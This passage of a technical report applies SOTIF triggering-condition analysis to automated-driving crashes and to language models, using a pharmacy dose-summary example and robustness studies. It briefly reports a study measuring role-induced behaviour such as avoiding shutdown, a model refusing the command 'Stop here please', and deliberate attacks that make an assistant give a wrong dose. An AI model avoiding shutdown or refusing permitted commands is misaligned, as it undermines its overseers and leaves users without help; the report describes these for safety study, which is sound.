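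Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and braked in time. Uber had changed the software both to keep an object's previous positions and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, so the simulation can't show which change would have saved her. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

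### What analysts could have known

The table compares the five crashes with what was known beforehand. The table's answers about searches are judgements, because nobody ran those searches on the software involved.

| Crash | Condition | Known beforehand? | Would a standard search have found it? | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Trailer crossing the road | Yes, as a crash type in NHTSA's research | Yes, if it included crossing traffic | Specification, probably also performance |
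| Culver City | Stationary fire engine revealed by a lane change | Probably | Probably | Unsettled |
| Tempe | Pedestrian with a bicycle away from a crossing | Partly, in Uber's operator training | Only with realistic classification errors | Both |
| Mountain View | Worn lane line near a clearer one | Yes, in Tesla's warnings | Uncertain, as the exact cause is unknown | Performance for the lane, specification for the barrier |
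| Delray Beach | Trailer crossing the road | Yes, from Williston | No search needed | At least specification, since Tesla didn't enforce the ODD |

None of these earlier sources was a catalogue of triggering conditions in ISO's sense. The evidence for Culver City is indirect. Scholtes and Eckstein found a warning about exactly this situation in a Tesla manual, but they published in 2021, and the driver's edition may not have included it.

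In the Tempe crash, the general triggering condition was obvious: a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber used dummies to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators encountered them "routinely" according to one part of the NTSB report and "occasionally" according to another, and either frequency is enough to justify listing the condition.

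Finding the failure itself would have been harder. A simulator that passed the planning software a perfect list of objects would have labelled the woman a pedestrian in every frame, and the car might well have predicted her path. Exposing the failure would have required either the real perception software or an error model that changed an object's class from frame to frame. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues exposed a similar failure with a simulated jaywalker.

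Even a good simulation might not have reproduced the steering error in the Mountain View crash. A tester could have faded one lane line and varied the position of the sun, but some other feature of that stretch of road may have caused the error. The driver's two earlier corrections were much more specific evidence than the warning in the manual.

In these cases, the companies largely knew about the triggering conditions. In Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach, the manufacturer had told drivers not to use the system in such places but still let them do so. In Tempe, Uber relied on its operator to handle a situation it had trained her for. If an analyst writes "the driver will intervene" beside a triggering condition, that claim about human attention needs evidence, just as a claim about a detector does.

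### Hindsight and selection

These comparisons make triggering conditions look easier to anticipate than they were, because the analyst already knows which one to look for. A broad entry such as "lane markings" will match many crashes after the fact, but a developer who reads it beforehand may have hundreds of other entries to consider. Most drives past a worn lane line also end safely.

A fairer test of the method would give analysts a pre-crash description of the system that doesn't mention the crash, and ask them to rank possible triggering conditions. Suppose the developer can test only 50 conditions. The method would have led to a test of the pedestrian with the bicycle if she ranked 12th, but not if she ranked 150th. The analysts should also do this for systems that never had a serious crash, because a method that predicts one for every system isn't informative.

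These investigations also can't show how common a condition is. Two of the five crashes involved crossing trailers, but 40% can't be taken as their share of all crashes involving perception. The NTSB took up the Williston case after learning of it from NHTSA's defect investigation, and near misses like those in Mountain View usually leave no public record.

Uber's own incident records would have been a misleading guide to which conditions mattered. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, in 25 cases from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking. In one of the others, the test vehicle struck a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian, so an analyst who ranked conditions by past incidents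 would have put rear-end collisions first and might have left out people crossing the road.

Estimating frequency also requires mileage data. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with automated control switched on. In its 2020 report on the Mountain View crash, the NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

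## Whether the analysis extends to language models

The cars in these crashes had a single task, and a collision was an obvious failure. A language model may be given very different tasks, such as translating a poem and then explaining a prescription. *Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) for driving fall between the two. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a VLA combines perception, reasoning about meaning and the choice of actions in one model.

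### A noise limit for each manoeuvre

Some failures of vision-language-action (VLA) models would be familiar to a SOTIF analyst. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that these models may detect objects that aren't there and brake for them, much as the braking system did for the road sign.

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured how much image noise a driving VLA tolerates. Both work at Nvidia and tested the company's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, first unaltered and then with each of eight alterations, for a total of 15,968 pairs of clip and alteration. The alterations were four levels of pixel noise, a darker image, a brighter image and two densities of fog.

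Their noise limit is the highest tested level at which the planned path's average error stays less than 15% above its value on clean images. Over all clips, the limit was 50. (The number is the standard deviation of the noise, and the highest level tested was 70.) They then calculated a limit for each manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit | Large path changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
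| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |

On these figures, the single limit of 50 is too strict for four of the six manoeuvres, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the clips, the limit was 70 in 87% of resamples for passing, but in only 56% for stop signals and 58% for intersections. The result for right turns is based on 40 clips. The 95% intervals for all six manoeuvres include both 50 and 70, so the data are compatible with one limit for all of them. Over the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the average error at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, just above the permitted 2.209. If the average error had been 5 millimetres smaller, the common limit would have been 70, which is too lax for the first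 two manoeuvres.

Alpamayo R1 also writes a reason for its plan, such as that the vehicle ahead is braking. The alteration changed this text in 34% of the pairs, and in those pairs the path shifted 5.3 times as much on average as when the text stayed the same. The last column gives the share of the pairs with changed text that fell in the two highest of six severity bands. This share is four times as high for stop signals as for lane keeping, even though stop signals have a looser noise limit. If the pairs with unchanged text are included, the shares are about 2.9% for stop signals and 0.8% for lane keeping. A large change of path doesn't necessarily cause a collision, and the experiment had no collision data. Still, the difference gives an analyst a reason to record the manoeuvre with the triggering condition, and to look at the worst errors as well as the average.

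### A medicine summary with mixed units

The terms need some adaptation to apply outside a vehicle. For a language model, the equivalent of the vehicle is the whole application, including the software that supplies the text and displays the answer.

Suppose a pharmacy uses a language model to rewrite prescriptions for patients. One prescription is for 2.5 mg of a liquid medicine that contains 10 mg per 5 mL, so the patient should take 1.25 mL. The model instead writes 2.5 mL, which is twice the prescribed dose.

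| Element of the method | In the medication assistant |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Restate a prescription in plain language without changing the dose, timing or warnings |
| Operating domain | Typed English prescriptions for one medicine and an adult patient |
| Triggering condition | Dose in milligrams and strength in milligrams per 5 mL in the same text |
| Functional insufficiency | The model sometimes attaches a number to the wrong unit |
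| Output insufficiency | "Take 2.5 mL" |
| Hazardous behaviour | The application shows the patient a doubled dose |
| Harm | Overdose, if nobody notices the error |

The table shows a performance insufficiency. If the only requirement was to "explain the dose clearly", there is also an insufficiency of specification, because nobody decided whether the assistant should convert doses to millilitres. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of unit error in medical calculations: omitting a conversion, converting incorrectly and misreading the unit. An analyst could test for each separately.

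To check that mixed units cause the error, a tester can write 400 prescriptions in two versions, one with the dose in millilitres and a mixed one with the dose in milligrams plus the strength. Suppose 18 summaries are wrong only in the mixed version and 2 only in the other. If the units made no difference, a split at least this uneven against the mixed version would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 times. This test is cleaner than the one with dark and bright coats because replacing a unit in a text leaves no editing artefacts. But a language model can answer the same text differently each time, so the tester should run each version repeatedly and compare error rates.

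The remedy may be to use a programmed component instead of the model. Salay and Czarnecki's rule was to avoid machine learning where such a component would do, and converting a dose takes one division. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) found that the remaining errors of language models included invented unit conversions. A programmed library that declined cases outside its scope was right in all 440 cases it covered.

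### Failures on describable inputs

The best argument for extending the method to language models is that they, like detectors, do worse on certain kinds of input that people can describe. If long texts, unusual formats, other languages or rare topics raise the error rate, an analyst can list these conditions, search for subsets of inputs on which the model does poorly, and monitor them in use.

In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models questions about patients' vital signs, presenting the same vital signs as structured data, in a fixed sentence template and in wording taken from real clinical notes. Most models exceeded 85% accuracy at looking up a value, but some scored below 15% at comparing values or counting abnormal ones. Accuracy was lower when the wording came from real notes.

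That wording also made the input longer, averaging 1,480 *tokens* (words or parts of words), compared with 745 for the structured data and 551 for the template, so some of the drop may be due to length. An analyst could separate the effect of length from that of wording by padding the structured version with irrelevant text. Many of the 17 models were also small, and even the strongest, GPT-5, is no longer current.

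Newer models make fewer such errors, though the remaining ones can be serious. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), four current models answered at least 99% of medical physics calculations correctly. The grader marked nine of their answers wrong, and three of those gave a radiation dose that was off by a factor of ten. With error rates this low, a test needs a great many examples from a slice to show that a model is weak on it.

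Monitoring is feasible too, at least for known kinds of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into the records of clinical AI agents. A program with fixed rules detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models 87%, and the two combined 97%. These rates may not hold for unanticipated kinds of fault.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test 1,000 prescriptions without seeing an error and then release an assistant that processes millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by running each input many times. The share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the input's *elicitation probability*, p. They convert it into a score:

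ψ = −log(−log p)

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores as a function of log n, where one input in n scores at least that high. Extending the line forecasts the score for larger n.

Suppose the worst 1% of prescriptions produce a wrong dose in at least 0.1% of answers, and the worst 0.1% do so in at least 1%. A line through these two points gives a wrong-dose rate of 4.6% for the worst prescription in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

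In one experiment, which involved no attempt to misuse the model, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, various roles and personalities. Multiple-choice questions then tested for behaviour such as avoiding a shutdown. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 roles, the researchers forecast the highest probability of an undesirable answer among 10,000 to 90,000 roles. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts matter most when no role in the small sample makes the undesirable answer more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

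Forecasting improves on counting failures, but it needs a behaviour defined in advance, so a forecast of wrong doses doesn't cover omitted warnings. It also assumes that later inputs resemble the tested ones. If the pharmacy's test contained no mixed units, the forecast may be far too low.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses related mathematics to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen risk level. If 99.9% of queries stay below that level, the chance for 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The paper's data consist of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. Paraphrases probably share many weaknesses, so the 7,725 texts provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent queries.

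### Objections, and what a narrow task changes

Most rows of the medication table would be hard to fill in for a general-purpose assistant. It accepts any text, so it has no bounded operating domain for tests to cover. Its users also invent tasks that no developer specified. If someone asks for advice on a family quarrel, no requirement defines what the answer should be, and calling every bad answer an insufficiency of specification wouldn't help anyone fix the problem.

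Both objections are much weaker when the application is narrow. The pharmacy chooses the task and can reject anything that isn't a prescription in a known format. It still can't control how the model was made. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that companies using a general-purpose model have minimal control over its training, whereas car makers could previously demand evidence about data and development. The pharmacy therefore has to rely more on testing and on checks around the model.

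Breadth only partly explains the lack of an agreed right answer. Even where a dose is clearly right or wrong, people disagree about whether an explanation is adequate. Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, had 62 Brazilian health professionals rate medication instructions from three older systems. In 15 of the 66 ratings of ChatGPT-4.0, the professionals judged that the instructions could lead to incorrect use. But their level of agreement varied widely across combinations of scenario and system, with the standard deviation of their overall scores ranging from 4% to 86% of the mean.

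Even calculations can lack a settled answer. In *MedPhysBench*, four of the nine answers marked wrong followed a published report where the benchmark departed from that report or left a factor unspecified. An audit in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* found that 28 of the 55 reference texts supplied to the models were wrong or incomplete.

Long conversations pose a different difficulty. ISO's definition of a scenario covers sequences of events, so it applies to conversations, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With ten kinds of message per turn, a conversation of 20 turns has 10²⁰ possible sequences. The model's earlier answers also become part of its later input, so an early mistake about a dose can carry over into later answers. An assistant that produces one summary and stops avoids these problems, but they return if patients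 can ask follow-up questions.

Finally, the harm depends on what people do with the answer. A doubled dose may be harmless for one medicine and fatal for another, and a pharmacist may catch the error. The pharmacy knows which medicines it dispenses and who checks the summaries, but evidence on the consequences is scarce. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a review of AI in medication safety that found only one study of systems in real clinical settings.

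A system can still be unsafe even when its task is narrow enough for the analysis to be possible. Feakins and colleagues tested four language models that turned 30 spoken commands into driving actions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, refused the command "Stop here please". In another run, the speech recogniser returned an empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 output a change to the left lane. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the total delay once reached 105 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.5 kilometres. Thirty commands are too few to estimate a failure rate, but each of these failures fits ISO's chain of causes. The lane change, for instance, involved both a limitation of the speech recogniser and the lack of a rule to do nothing when there is no command.

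### Deliberate attacks

ISO assigns attacks on vehicle security to ISO/SAE 21434, and a language model needs a similar division between accidental failures and attacks. An analyst can estimate how often prescriptions mix units by accident. If somebody deliberately writes a text to make the assistant give a wrong dose, that estimate no longer applies, and neither do forecasts from ordinary queries, because the attacker can repeat whatever works. One repair may help against both accidents and attacks, but evidence about accidents can't replace an analysis of attacks.

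### Who uses these terms

The vocabulary of ISO 21448 seems to have reached language models mainly through automotive research. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work for a developer, relate their noise limits to the standard's clauses on triggering conditions and acceptance criteria. They also state that automotive safety standards don't yet cover vision-language-action (VLA) planners, and call their analysis exploratory. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) discusses language models in driver assistance under ISO 21448, but finds that the standard doesn't specify how engineers should expose and compare ambiguous interpretations of a scene.

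Examples from outside the car industry are hard to find. The medical studies examine similar problems under names such as robustness and failure modes. A pharmacy could use ISO's terms in its own analysis, but ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to road vehicles, so neither is a standard it could comply with.
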